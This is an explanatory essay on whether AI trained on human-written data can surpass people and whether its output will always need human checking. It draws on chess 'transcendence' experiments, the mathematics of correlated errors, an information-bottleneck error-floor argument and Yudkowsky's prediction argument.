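# Whether AI trained on human data will always need people to check that its output makes real-world sense

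## The claim, its steps and the terms it uses

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which learned most of what they can do from things people wrote, such as books, articles, web pages and computer code. Many people reason from this that a system with only human work to learn from can never become better than the people who did the work, so people will always have to check whether its output makes sense in the real world.

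The idea circulates in several versions. Kumalo (2026), in *Perfect artificial intelligence is an illusion*, a South African newspaper column, holds that AI is bound to be imperfect because humans train it. Triscritti and Kurtzig, in *The companies cutting humans for AI*, write from inside the AI business and want companies to build human validation into their AI workflows "permanently". Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

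1. The system learns only from human output.
2. So it cannot do better than the humans who produced that output (the ceiling claim).
3. So it cannot tell by itself whether one of its outputs fits the world.
4. So people must always check.

Each "so" in the list needs an unstated assumption. The ceiling claim assumes that a learner cannot improve on its material, for example by combining sources or making fewer slips than they contain. Kumalo's premise does not establish this ceiling, since a system can be imperfect and still beat every person. Step 2 only weakly supports step 3, because people can usually tell whether an answer makes sense, and a system at exactly the human level could too. Step 3 therefore needs separate support, usually the claim that people judge sense by means they never fully wrote down. *Built-In Error*, a November 2026 essay by ephektikoi, argues along these lines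 that most practical knowledge of bodies, tools and skills never became text, and that where writers disagree, the written record holds both answers with nothing to mark the right one. Step 4 then assumes that only a person can do the checking, and that this will not change.

In practice, too, one step can hold without another. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, pairs two results. Gemini Deep Think, a Google model, scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model answered correctly about half the time, compared with 90.1% for people. The two scores may come from different models, so they do not prove that one system has both the strength and the weakness, but they do show that success at a hard task guarantees little about success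 at an easy one.

An output makes real-world sense if it fits the facts and practical constraints of the situation it is about, and fluent text can fail that test badly. In September 2023 VG, Norway's largest newspaper, ran an AI-written summary with the false claim that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot. A photographer had taken pictures of him dressed as a Viking, and the error came from a single misread word, according to Social Europe's *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking*. Anyone with the article open would have caught it. A system could summarise better than most journalists on average and still make that mistake. The ceiling claim would then be false, but the newspaper would still need to check the summaries. Conversely, a program that writes code no better than an ordinary programmer is consistent with the ceiling claim, yet an automatic test may catch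 its bugs without anyone looking.

### How developers make a language model

Step 1 is a claim about training, and it fitted the models of 2022 much better than it fits those of 2026.

Training starts with a network whose internal numbers, called weights, are random. Developers feed it an enormous amount of text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on AI capabilities and risks, this process uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Developers call this stage pre-training and its product a base model.

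In *ChatGPT and Other Language AIs Are Nothing without Humans* (2023), an essay that Scientific American reprinted, the sociologist John P. Nelson imagined a model trained on seven sentences. Three read "Bears are secretly robots", one calls bears large, furry animals, and the other three concern claws, noses and fish. After the words "Bears are", a model that learned these counts exactly would give "secretly" a probability of 75% and "large" 25%.

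The model's output then depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable output. The setting works by raising each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the robots get 90%, and at T = 0.1 the odds in their favour are 59,049 to 1. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable output. This removes rare slips, but if the most probable output is a shared error, a mistake that many sources make in the same way, the model almost always repeats it.

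A base model continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, many of them written by people. In the standard procedure for the next stage, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, people rank them, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the ranking. Developers then adjust the language model until its answers score higher with the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version. Some developers use a language model to rank the answers instead, which costs less but may pass on that model's biases.

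Up to this point, nearly all the data is human-generated, meaning text, examples, labels and ratings that people made. The term excludes results from a game, program, instrument or experiment. Text or rankings from another model are a borderline case, because that model also learned from people.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is an exception to this pattern. The model attempts a problem many times, and an automatic test scores each attempt, for instance by comparing the final answer with a stored one or by running the code. As with human ratings, training increases the expected reward, E[r(o)], where o is an output the model produces and r(o) is the reward for it. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) explains that the two methods differ in the source of r, which is a network's estimate of what people would prefer under human feedback and a fixed rule under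 verifiable rewards. A fixed rule rewards a method that works whether or not any person has used it before or would have liked it.

In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, credited this stage with most of the year's progress in capability. He wrote that models stayed about the same size while reinforcement learning runs grew much longer. Current leading models are therefore not limited to human-generated data, so step 1, as worded, is false of them.

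The argument can still rest on a weaker premise than step 1, which is that models start from human data and, for many tasks, have little else to go on. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source". It strengthens attempts the model already makes but can't strengthen ones it never makes, and the initial attempts come largely from human text. The training also needs a way to test those attempts. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (September 2025) described the method as "largely confined to formal settings", with limited carry-over to open-ended reasoning. For example, a program can check a sum, but it has no fixed rule for grading a letter of condolence.

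### Three jobs that go by the name of checking

A check is any procedure that sorts acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. A person, a program, an instrument or another model can carry it out. Many checks compare an output with ground truth, which is the correct answer or the actual outcome, such as the time that the clock really shows. People also use the word for other kinds of work, and Triscritti and Kurtzig describe a case that involves all of them. A product manager set an AI agent to build a weekly performance dashboard. The dashboard looked right and went out with little oversight, but the agent had been counting free-trial users as paying customers. Some months later the company moved its advertising money based on the dashboard, and sales fell.

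Once someone knew to look for the error, a short program could have found it by comparing the customer list with the payments.

Deciding what the company wanted is a different job. Somebody had to define "customer" as a person who pays before a program had any ground truth to compare the chart with. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term goal misspecification for errors of this kind, in which the objective that developers specify is an imperfect proxy for the one they intend. More computing power would not have helped the agent much if nobody had told it which customers mattered.

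The manager also has to answer for the lost quarter, however good the tests were. In their newspaper column *The discipline of evaluation*, Ng and Ng similarly distinguish between specifying the work, verifying its parts and taking responsibility for the conclusion. They argue that a machine can help with the verifying but has "no standing, no accountability, and nothing at stake". The column is an opinion piece and a weak source, but the distinction is sound, since a person can be responsible for a result without being the person best placed to find its faults.

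Showing that an output needs a check doesn't show that a person must do it. An essay in Social Europe moves from the first claim to the second when it argues that making things has become easy while "a check still takes a person". It cites a spring 2026 survey of more than 2,000 American workers, in which 57% of managers had fixed or redone work that a colleague had produced by relying too heavily on AI, and 77% of respondents reviewed AI-assisted work more carefully than work done by hand. The survey is decent evidence of who does the checking in offices at present, but it doesn't show how much of that checking a program could take over.

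Evidence that AI output needs human checking now does not show that it always will. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, human verification "remains necessary" in high-stakes settings such as medicine and finance. The stated reason is that current systems are unreliable, and that reason weakens as the systems improve. Clock reading is a small example of how fast they can improve. When ClockBench was new, The Decoder reported that the best model read 13.3% of the clocks correctly and people 89.1%. By the time of the 2026 AI Index, the best model had reached about half, while the human score had moved by one point. Both model scores were too low to trust a model to read clocks unchecked, but neither is a reason to think that models will always need checking. A claim about "always" needs a reason that would still hold if the systems performed better.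 One such reason might be that someone has to say what people want or answer for the result.

### Three positions on the ceiling

Nelson's essay is a strong popular statement of the view that models depend on human knowledge and cannot evaluate it. He argues that they remix what people have written and then need more people to judge the result. He points to the hundreds of Kenyan workers who read and labelled violent and racist text, for no more than $2 an hour, so that ChatGPT would not copy it. He was writing about the ChatGPT of 2023, before verifiable rewards became a major part of training. He says a model will always need people if it is to keep improving, which is a claim about training and not about who reads each answer. The sociologist Harry Collins gives an academic version, in which ChatGPT "does not know what truth is" because it lacks human socialisation. Automatic scoring of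 mathematics would not answer that objection.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, prominent reinforcement learning researchers, largely accept that systems that imitate people or aim to please human raters face a ceiling. They expect data from the results of a system's own actions to remove it. People would still set the goals in their scheme.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the ceiling claim. In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they see no limit in principle, partly because people record events they cannot predict, so a program might have to predict better than the people who wrote the records in order to predict what they contain. They treat whether existing methods are enough as a separate question. They wrote that the language models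 of early 2025 looked "not quite there yet", though a later note on the same page reports signs that models had begun to do new mathematics.

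## Chess models that outplayed every player in their training data

Chess allows a clean test of the ceiling claim. Players have numerical ratings, so researchers can choose how strong the players in the training data are and then rate the model on the same scale. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small language models on the games of weak and average players, and two of the three became far stronger than anyone whose games they had learned from. The researchers use "transcendence" to mean that a model scores higher than the best single source of its training data.

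The idea came from Maia 1, an earlier program that imitates human chess players. Maia 1 learned only from players rated between 1100 and 1200, yet it consistently played at about 1500, according to a blog post by Zhang and Malach (2024), also titled *Transcendence*.

Zhang and colleagues drew the training data for their own models from about a billion games that people played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess site. They trained three models, using only games by players rated below 1000 for the first, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. An average player is rated around 1500. Each model had 50 million weights, far fewer than a chatbot has, and learned to predict the next character in game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6". The models had no access to a board, a list of rules or players' ratings. The records did include each game's result, which the models learned to predict like the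 rest of the text, but training gave no reward for winning.

To rate the models, the researchers first had Stockfish, a strong chess engine with adjustable difficulty, play several hundred games on Lichess against Maia programs of known strength. From these games, they estimated ratings of about 1552, 1842 and 2142 for Stockfish's levels 1, 3 and 5. Each model then played 100 games against each level, losing any game in which it failed to produce a legal move within five tries.

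At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most probable move, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. For the model capped at 1000, that is a lead of about 500 rating points over its cap. Under the standard rating formula, a player with a 500-point lead should take about 95% of the points in a match. The uncertainty in Stockfish's ratings was only about 45 to 59 points, too little to explain that lead. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap, and the other two exceeded theirs only at low temperatures.

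The ceiling claim is therefore false as a general rule, since these models learned only from human games and outplayed the people who produced them. But they played only at the level of an average player on an online chess site, so the experiment is no evidence against the narrower claim that such a system can't outplay the best humans.

### Why the temperature matters

The mathematics gives the ceiling claim more credit than the headline result does. Suppose that k players supply the games. In a position x, player i chooses move y with probability fᵢ(y|x), and a reward r(x, y) measures how good the move is. Write R(f) for the average reward of a way of playing f. A model f transcends its sources if

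R(f) > max R(fᵢ),

where the maximum runs over all k players. A model that learns perfectly from the pooled games gives each move the average of the players' probabilities:

f̄(y|x) = (f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)) / k.

Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling from this mixture never beats the best player, because the mixture's reward is the average of the players' rewards, and an average cannot exceed the highest value in it. More data would not help, because the proof assumes unlimited data. So the intuition behind the ceiling claim is correct for a model that reproduces its sources' habits in proportion, provided each player is equally likely to supply the move in every position.

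Their other main proposition concerns a model that favours its top choice. If always playing the most probable move earns more than the best player earns, then there is some temperature below 1 at which the model transcends, and it also does so at every lower temperature. If the top choice does not earn more, no such temperature exists. (The proof uses a slightly different temperature formula from the usual one, but both lead to the top choice near zero.)

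Picking the most probable move amounts to holding a vote. Zhang and Malach illustrate this with a novice called Ben, who plays in front of an auditorium of 1000-rated players. Before each move they all shout their advice, and Ben plays the move he hears loudest. Each of them might blunder once or twice in a game, but they seldom suggest the same blunder at the same moment, so Ben plays better than any of them.

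### When errors cancel and when they do not

If three players face the same position, each might play the right move 60% of the time and a particular wrong move the other 40%, with a different wrong move for each player. In their pooled games, the right move has a probability of 60%, while each of the three wrong moves has 40% divided by three, or 13.3%.

A model that samples from this mixture at temperature 1 is right 60% of the time, the same rate as each player. At temperature 0.5, we square the probabilities and rescale them. The right move gets 0.36 and the three wrong moves get about 0.018 each, for a total of 0.413, so the model is right 87% of the time. Near temperature zero, it almost always plays the right move. This works without better players or anyone labelling the right move, because the players' errors are spread over three moves, which leaves each wrong move less likely than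 the right one.

Now give the same three players a position with a tempting trap. All of them fall for the same wrong move 60% of the time and find the right one 40% of the time. Favouring the top choice makes this model worse:

| Temperature | Chance of the right move if the players make different errors | Chance of the right move if they share one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 31% |
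| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

A thousand more players with the same weakness would leave the right-hand column unchanged.

The vote can pick the right move even when that move has less than a majority. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two players who are usually wrong but make different mistakes. If each player finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise makes the same mistake, different from the other player's, the mixture gives the right move 40% and each mistake 30%. Choosing the most likely move is then right every time, although each player alone is wrong more often than not.

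Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can outperform even a single player it learned from, if that player knows the best move but sometimes plays a random one, because the best move remains the most common. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) similarly treats a larger language model as a teacher that occasionally makes mistakes when a smaller model learns from it. Assuming that mistakes are random makes the learner's task easier. A player who misunderstands a type of endgame will repeatedly make the same mistake in it, and choosing the most common move from that player's games will preserve the mistake.

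Most real crowds fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, gives a formula for how many independent votes a crowd is worth:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, every vote counts in full, and a majority of 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time is right about 98% of the time. If ρ is 0.3, eight votes are worth only 2.6. As N grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so at that correlation even a million votes are worth no more than about 3.3.

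The variance of the vote shows the same limit. If N voters are each right with probability p, and the correlation between any two is ρ, the share of correct votes has a variance of p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. According to *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), as N grows this shrinks to zero for independent voters but settles at p(1 − p)ρ for correlated ones. There will therefore always be questions on which most of the crowd goes wrong together. A model that learns from millions of games draws on so many votes that scattered errors almost disappear, but shared errors remain.

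### Why one model stopped at its cap

Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed because its players' moves were too alike. In their account, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes scattered mistakes, so voting removes the mistakes and leaves play of about 1500. A 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way because, on this view, average players mostly miss the same things.

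To test the idea, the researchers took positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games and measured how widely the players' choices spread over the legal moves. They used entropy, which is highest when all the moves are equally common. Average entropy was highest for players rated under 1000, lower for those under 1300 and lowest for those under 1500, as the explanation predicts.

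This evidence is fairly thin. It comes from only three models, and the positions that many players reach come mainly from openings and endgames. All three models also finished at roughly the same strength. A network with 50 million weights that has to work out the position from a string of moves may be unable to play much better than 1500, whoever it learns from. The entropy figures cannot rule that out. Training a larger model on the same games would help separate the two explanations.

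There is better evidence that low temperature works by preventing blunders. The researchers used Stockfish to analyse 100 games by the 1000 model, comparing each move the model played at temperature 0.001 with 100 moves it might have played at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions, so a small number of critical moments accounted for much of the improvement. The model still did not play like an expert. Its move matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6% at temperature 1. A move can be good without being Stockfish's first choice, but the crowd's most common move was clearly often not the best available.

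The model also had to estimate what players of this kind would do in positions that none of them had faced, because almost every chess position after about move 15 is new. There were no votes to count in those positions, so the model must have learned something general about their play.

### Learning from specialists

Voting works when every source answers every question. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this route skill denoising and describe two others. In skill selection, the model answers each question as the relevant specialist would. In skill generalization, it combines knowledge from different sources to answer a question that none could answer alone.

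The researchers tested all three with invented facts, so that the model could not have seen the answers before. They took a network of real facts from Wikidata, an online database, kept its structure and replaced the names of people, places and things with fictional ones. Simulated experts then wrote short paragraphs of sentences in the form "The [relation] of [one thing] is [another]", and the researchers trained an existing language model on these paragraphs.

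In the denoising test, each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its top choice. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed near 20%, as the proof about mixtures predicts. On a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 experts agree on the right answer while the other 80 scatter over many wrong ones, so the right answer is usually the most common. But the researchers built this scatter into the data by drawing each expert's errors independently, and they acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

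Skill selection can work despite shared misconceptions, as long as people write mostly about what they know. Imagine a lawyer and a cryptographer who are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 10% of the time on the other's. Each scores 50% on a test split evenly between the two subjects. If specialists write 90% of the text on their own subject, a model that samples from the text at temperature 1 is right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, which beats both sources. The earlier proof does not rule this out because it applies only when both people are equally likely to supply the answer to every question.

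Abreu and colleagues state the condition for two sources, a and b, as a formula:

E[(r(a) − r(b)) × (g(a) − g(b))] > 0.

Here r is how well a source answers a given question, g is the probability that text on that question comes from that source, and E is the average over the test. The condition is that whoever writes more about a question should, on the whole, also be better at answering it. In their experiment, experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts could produce a model with near-perfect accuracy if there were enough of them and they kept to their subjects.

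Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, had already identified specialization as a way past the ceiling, but he noted that it could fail when the people who write most about a topic know least, as may happen with conspiracy theories. In the example above, if the lawyer wrote 90% of the text on cryptography and the cryptographer wrote 90% of the text on law, the model's accuracy would fall to 18%.

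Skill generalization was harder for the models. If one expert knows which company a person works for and another knows where that company has its headquarters, neither can say which city the person's employer is based in. Abreu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2, a model with a billion weights, on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step questions that individual experts could answer. The model answered 34% of the two-step questions that spanned two experts' knowledge, compared with 20% for a baseline that relied on simple shortcuts. More varied wording of the single facts raised the score to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, the score exceeded 60%. Writing out the step turns the problem into skill selection, because some expert knows the answer to each half of the question.

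### What removing errors cannot do

Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise, or that it has gained new abstract reasoning. A vote can only select a move that at least one of its sources would make. A whole game can still be new, because no single 1000-rated player would have made all of its moves in a row, even though each move was within the reach of such players. A program that learns from results, as AlphaGo Zero did in the game of Go, does not have this limit.

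By Cunningham's definitions, one kind of superhuman system makes smaller errors than the average person. A stronger kind, which matches the meaning of transcendence, beats the best single person over a whole set of questions. The strongest kind beats, on each question, whichever person answered that question best. He argues that removing noise and picking out specialists can produce the weaker kinds but not the strongest. That would also require something like filling the gaps between what different people know, noticing patterns that people miss or using knowledge that people have but can't put into words. The two-step questions of Abreu and colleagues are a modest example of filling gaps, though they say their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

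Cunningham found little evidence of the strongest kind when he wrote, but he noted that many tests could not have revealed it. If a test's answer key consists of human judgements, a model loses marks for being right where the humans are wrong. Chess avoids this problem because the rules decide who won.

### Tests on language models

The chess experiment is hard to repeat on a large language model because web text cannot be sorted by its writers' skill, as Lichess games can be sorted by rating. Zhang and colleagues did test the effect of temperature on language models of up to 7 billion weights. The models answered questions about Wikipedia passages better as the temperature fell. This is consistent with lower temperatures removing errors, but it does not show transcendence, because the models were compared with themselves at higher temperatures and not with the people who wrote their training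 text.

A later paper, *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026), found that some models stay accurate as the temperature rises, while the accuracy of others collapses. Ruling out improbable tokens made the fragile models more accurate at a temperature of 1.3, but it did not help the robust ones at 0.7 or 1.0 on two standard tests, one of school mathematics and one of broader knowledge. Robust models probably make few scattered errors at ordinary temperatures, and if so, choosing the most probable answer can add little to their ability.

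*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) is the most direct test of how independent and shared errors in training data affect language models. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared with one correct solution and one wrong one. In one version of the data, the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem. The models then solved test problems by always taking their top choice, and a computer algebra program checked the answers. With 86 million weights, the models trained on random errors got 52.8% right, and those trained on the rule-based errors got 35.5%.

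Krestnikov also measured how much probability the models gave to the correct solution compared with every error that his program could have generated. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50%. When the errors were random, the 86-million-weight models gave it 59.0%, so they favored it slightly more than copying frequencies would explain. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, they gave it 48.8%, which amounts to no preference after allowing for the lengths of the solutions. The difference between random and consistent errors persisted in models of up to 3 billion weights. When the false rule supplied 80% of the solutions, the models preferred the false answer in 90% of comparisons.

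The study is limited to one author's work on models far smaller than commercial ones, and he makes no claims about commercial models. The models did somewhat favor the truth over one false rule of a different design, for reasons he could not establish. He also withdrew three claims from an earlier version after better measurements failed to support them, including the claim that models filter out complicated false rules more strongly than simple ones. The remaining finding, that consistent errors are much harder for training to remove than scattered ones, matches the voting example well.

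Separate models can also make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%, because models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

One possible remedy is to give more weight to more skilled sources. *REALM* (2026) describes a way to do this when developers train a language model on labels from people of unequal skill. It treats each label as a mixture of the best answer and a random guess, and it estimates each person's skill from the labels alone. But the method assumes that people who don't know the answer guess at random. If most of them held the same misconception, their agreement would probably earn them the highest skill estimates.

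## A proof of an error floor, and a test on planetary orbits

A system that learns only from people should keep the mistakes people share, since voting removes only mistakes that vary from person to person. Rodriguez Dominguez (2026) sets out to prove in a preprint, *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, that some error must remain however large the model is and however much human data it has. He is a quantitative analyst at a Spanish bank and a doctoral student in computer science. His theorem is the strongest formal version of the ceiling claim, and its assumptions show what the claim depends on.

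### The theorem and its three assumptions

A question X has a correct answer Y*, which the learner never sees. The learner instead sees S, a human signal such as a label, a ranking or a passage of text, which depends on Y* but may distort it. People make random mistakes, have systematic preferences (for confident answers, say), and lose detail when they put what they know into words.

A model f then has two error rates. R_H(f) is its average error judged against the human signals, and R*(f) is its average error judged against the correct answers. Training works directly only on the first. The model's excess error, E*(f), is R*(f) minus the lowest R* that any model of its kind could reach. Rodriguez Dominguez assumes that:

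1. everything the learner finds out about Y* during training comes through the human signals;
2. with enough data, training reaches the lowest possible R_H;
3. the models with the lowest R_H are not the models with the lowest R*, and even the best of them has an excess error of γ_H, which is greater than zero.

He concludes that the excess error never settles below γ_H. In symbols, if fₙ is the model after training on n examples,

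lim inf E*(fₙ) ≥ γ_H > 0 as n → ∞.

The proof is short. By the second assumption, training ends at a model that fits the human signals as well as any model can. By the third, every such model has an excess error of at least γ_H, so the trained model has one too. (A few technical conditions guarantee that the limit behaves properly.)

The theorem therefore assumes the positive floor it is supposed to establish. It is still useful for making clear that anyone who believes in the ceiling has to defend the claim that the best fit to human data differs from the truth. Random errors alone don't create such a difference. If people guess the weight of an ox and their errors average out to zero, the best fit to their guesses under the usual squared-error measure is the true weight, so γ_H is zero. Rodriguez Dominguez counts random noise as one of three contributions to the floor, which is a mistake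 when the noise averages out to zero and data are unlimited.

He also derives floors in six mathematical settings, from information theory to category theory, and most of them need a similar assumption. The causal version is more informative because it specifies when a floor must appear, namely when there are questions on which people would respond in the same way whichever of two answers was correct. Another of the six, that training on human ratings always misses the best answer if the raters' bias varies between answers, is false as stated. Raters who only overrate the best answer have such a bias, and they still lead the model to that answer.

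### Why processing cannot add information

The information-theoretic version relies on a standard result called the data-processing inequality: processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures in bits how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. In training, the correct answers influence the human signals, and the signals determine the model's weights, Θ. If the correct answers have no other route to the weights, then

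I(Y*; Θ) ≤ I(Y*; S).

A thermometer that shows only whole degrees is a simple case. No calculation on its reading can recover the tenths.

The inequality applies to all the signals taken together, so the number of people can matter a great deal. If both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely beforehand, settling it takes 1 bit of information. One person who is right 60% of the time supplies about 0.03 bits. A group of 101 such people who err independently supplies at least 0.85 bits, because their majority is nearly always right. If all 101 hold the same belief for the same reason, they still supply only about 0.03 bits.

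Suppose a quiz has many types of question. On 90% of the types, people err independently and each person is right 70% of the time. On the other 10%, everyone gives the same wrong answer. Each person scores 63% overall. A model that learns from unlimited answers and always gives the most common one avoids the random errors but repeats the shared ones, so its error is 10%. If the model also has an outside test, such as a measurement or a program it can run, and the test gives the right answer on half of the types that everyone gets wrong, the error falls to 5%.

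The 10% error floor holds in this example, but the model still beats every person who supplied its data by 27 percentage points. The theorem measures a model's distance from the best possible performance and has no term for how well people do, so it does not prove the ceiling claim even if all its assumptions hold.

It gives little support to human checking either. The errors that remain at the floor are ones people share, so a reviewer with the same misconception would approve them. The outside test reduces the error.

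Rodriguez Dominguez proves this part himself. If S_H is the human signal and S_A is an auxiliary one, the information in the two together is

I(Y*; S_H, S_A) = I(Y*; S_H) + I(Y*; S_A | S_H),

where the last term is what the auxiliary signal adds for someone who already has the human one. If that term is positive, the floor can fall, and if the auxiliary signal supplies everything that was missing, the floor vanishes. His examples of auxiliary signals are program execution, tools and retrieval, in which a model looks things up. Retrieval deserves some caution, because a search that returns pages by people with the same misconception adds nothing, while one that returns a table of measurements may add a lot. He expects output from another model to smooth out noise without adding much that is new. Developers who train on automatic scores already break his first assumption wherever such scores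 exist.

The floor may be harder to remove when the missing information concerns what people want. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models a person who has something in mind, compresses it into a judgement and then expresses the judgement as feedback. In the simplest case, where the person might want any of M equally likely things and the feedback conveys C bits, the learner's error rate is at least

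1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M.

With 1,024 possibilities and 4 bits of feedback, the learner guesses wrong at least half the time. Cao argues that more labels of the same kind cannot reduce this minimum error rate while C stays fixed. Richer feedback can, but it has to come from the person, because no instrument measures what a customer meant to order. The error floor matters for deciding what the output is for, and much less for checking whether a finished output is true.

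### What the experiments measured

Rodriguez Dominguez tested his theory on four small problems. In the first, he trained three language models to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. He compared training on the human choices alone with training on a hybrid score that also used TinyLlama, a small language model. Accuracy was 0.399, 0.433 and 0.441 with human choices alone, and at best 0.458, 0.440 and 0.465 with the hybrid score. Guessing gives 0.5, so all six results are below chance.

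Scores consistently below chance usually come from a fault in the set-up, such as reversed labels or ties that count as errors. Other results also raise doubts. When he reversed 40% of the training labels at random, the weakest model's accuracy fell by only one point, so it seems to have learned very little from the labels. The scores also didn't level off as they would at a floor. The largest model's human-only accuracy rose from 0.349 to 0.457 as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 16,000. He writes that the hybrid matched or exceeded human-only training across sizes, but at 8,000 pairs human-only training did better for all three models.

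Even if this experiment had worked well, it could not have found the error floor. The test answers were human preferences, so there was no independent truth to compare the models with, and TinyLlama had also learned from human text.

The second problem was artificial and had a known correct answer. Accuracy was 51.0% with no weight on the simulated human signal and 49.3% with full weight on it, which is close to guessing throughout. However, another measure of error grew as the human signal gained weight.

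In the school mathematics test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions. It scored 69.6% with only the human signal, 98.3% with the two signals weighted equally, and 100% with only the auxiliary signal. But the auxiliary signal was a comparison with the stored correct answer, so the experiment shows only that a system with the answer key can use it. On a programming test, the human signal alone scored 48.1% and the auxiliary signal alone scored 100%. The mixture of the two still scored 48.1%, because the way he rescaled the two scores cancelled the benefit.

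None of this undermines the data-processing inequality, which is a mathematical theorem. But the experiments don't show that real human data has an error floor, or how high one might be.

### Conservation of information and model collapse

*Model Collapse without Human Intelligence*, a 2026 blog post on a York University site, makes a looser argument for a stronger conclusion. It applies to AI the principle of *conservation of information*, developed by William Dembski, a leading proponent of intelligent design. Suppose a treasure hunter on a large island has a probability p of finding the treasure unaided, and a good map would raise it to q. If the hunter picks a map at random, the probability of getting a good one is at most p/q. With p at one in a million and q at one in ten, that is at most one in 100,000. Finding a good map at random and then using it is therefore no more likely to succeed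 than searching unaided, and the same limit applies to finding a guide to the maps.

The arithmetic is right for a hunter who chooses blindly. If good maps were more common than p/q, following a random one would succeed more often than p, and so would on average beat having no map. But a hunter who digs, looks and remembers which holes were empty gets information from the island. The post concludes that an AI system can never exceed its human input unless a conscious agent steps in. That does not follow. The post itself allows that the necessary knowledge may come from "other external sources", and the result of an experiment is one of these.

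The post's practical example is model collapse, which can occur when each generation of a model trains on the output of the one before. Rare content disappears first. If one sentence in 1,000 mentions a particular disease, a random sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of not mentioning it, and a model trained only on a sample without it cannot relearn it. Shumailov and co-authors brought the problem to wide attention in 2024. Later work found that adding generated text to the original data, instead of replacing that data, avoids the collapse. The danger therefore comes from training on generated text alone, which developers don't do if they keep their human text and add results from automatic tests. Keeping an archive of human writing also doesn't require people to check each new output.

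### The astronomer's journal

The data-processing inequality limits what a learner can extract from S but not how much S contains, and human writing can contain much more than its writers understood.

Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument on the If Anyone Builds It website with the example of Tycho Brahe, a Danish astronomer who spent decades recording the positions of the planets. Brahe did not find the laws behind them, but Kepler used his records to discover that planets move in ellipses, and that work led to Newton's theory of gravitation. An AI system that knew only texts from before 1601 might have to predict each position of Mars that Brahe would write down next. From the Earth, Mars sometimes seems to stop and move backwards for a while. Training would strengthen whatever parts of the system helped it predict when that happens, so training would reward the system for working out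 how planets move, even though no text it had read contained the answer.

The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's online essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (April 2023), where he argues that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Somebody can multiply 89 by 97 and write "8,633 = 89 × 97", but a model predicting what follows the equals sign must factor 8,633, which is harder. The results section of a scientific paper is a more practical example. The researchers only had to run the experiment and report what happened, but a model needs to know something about the subject to predict the results.

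To predict a writer's mistakes, a model has to identify when that writer will go wrong, and it may also have learned the right answer. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Some readers objected in the comments. One argued that an objective with room above human level is weak evidence of what a particular system will achieve. Yudkowsky endorsed a narrower reading, in which the task keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. That claim is sound, but rewarding a skill does not make it attainable. Yudkowsky himself accepts that a language model won't factor the products of large primes, however often they appear in its training text.

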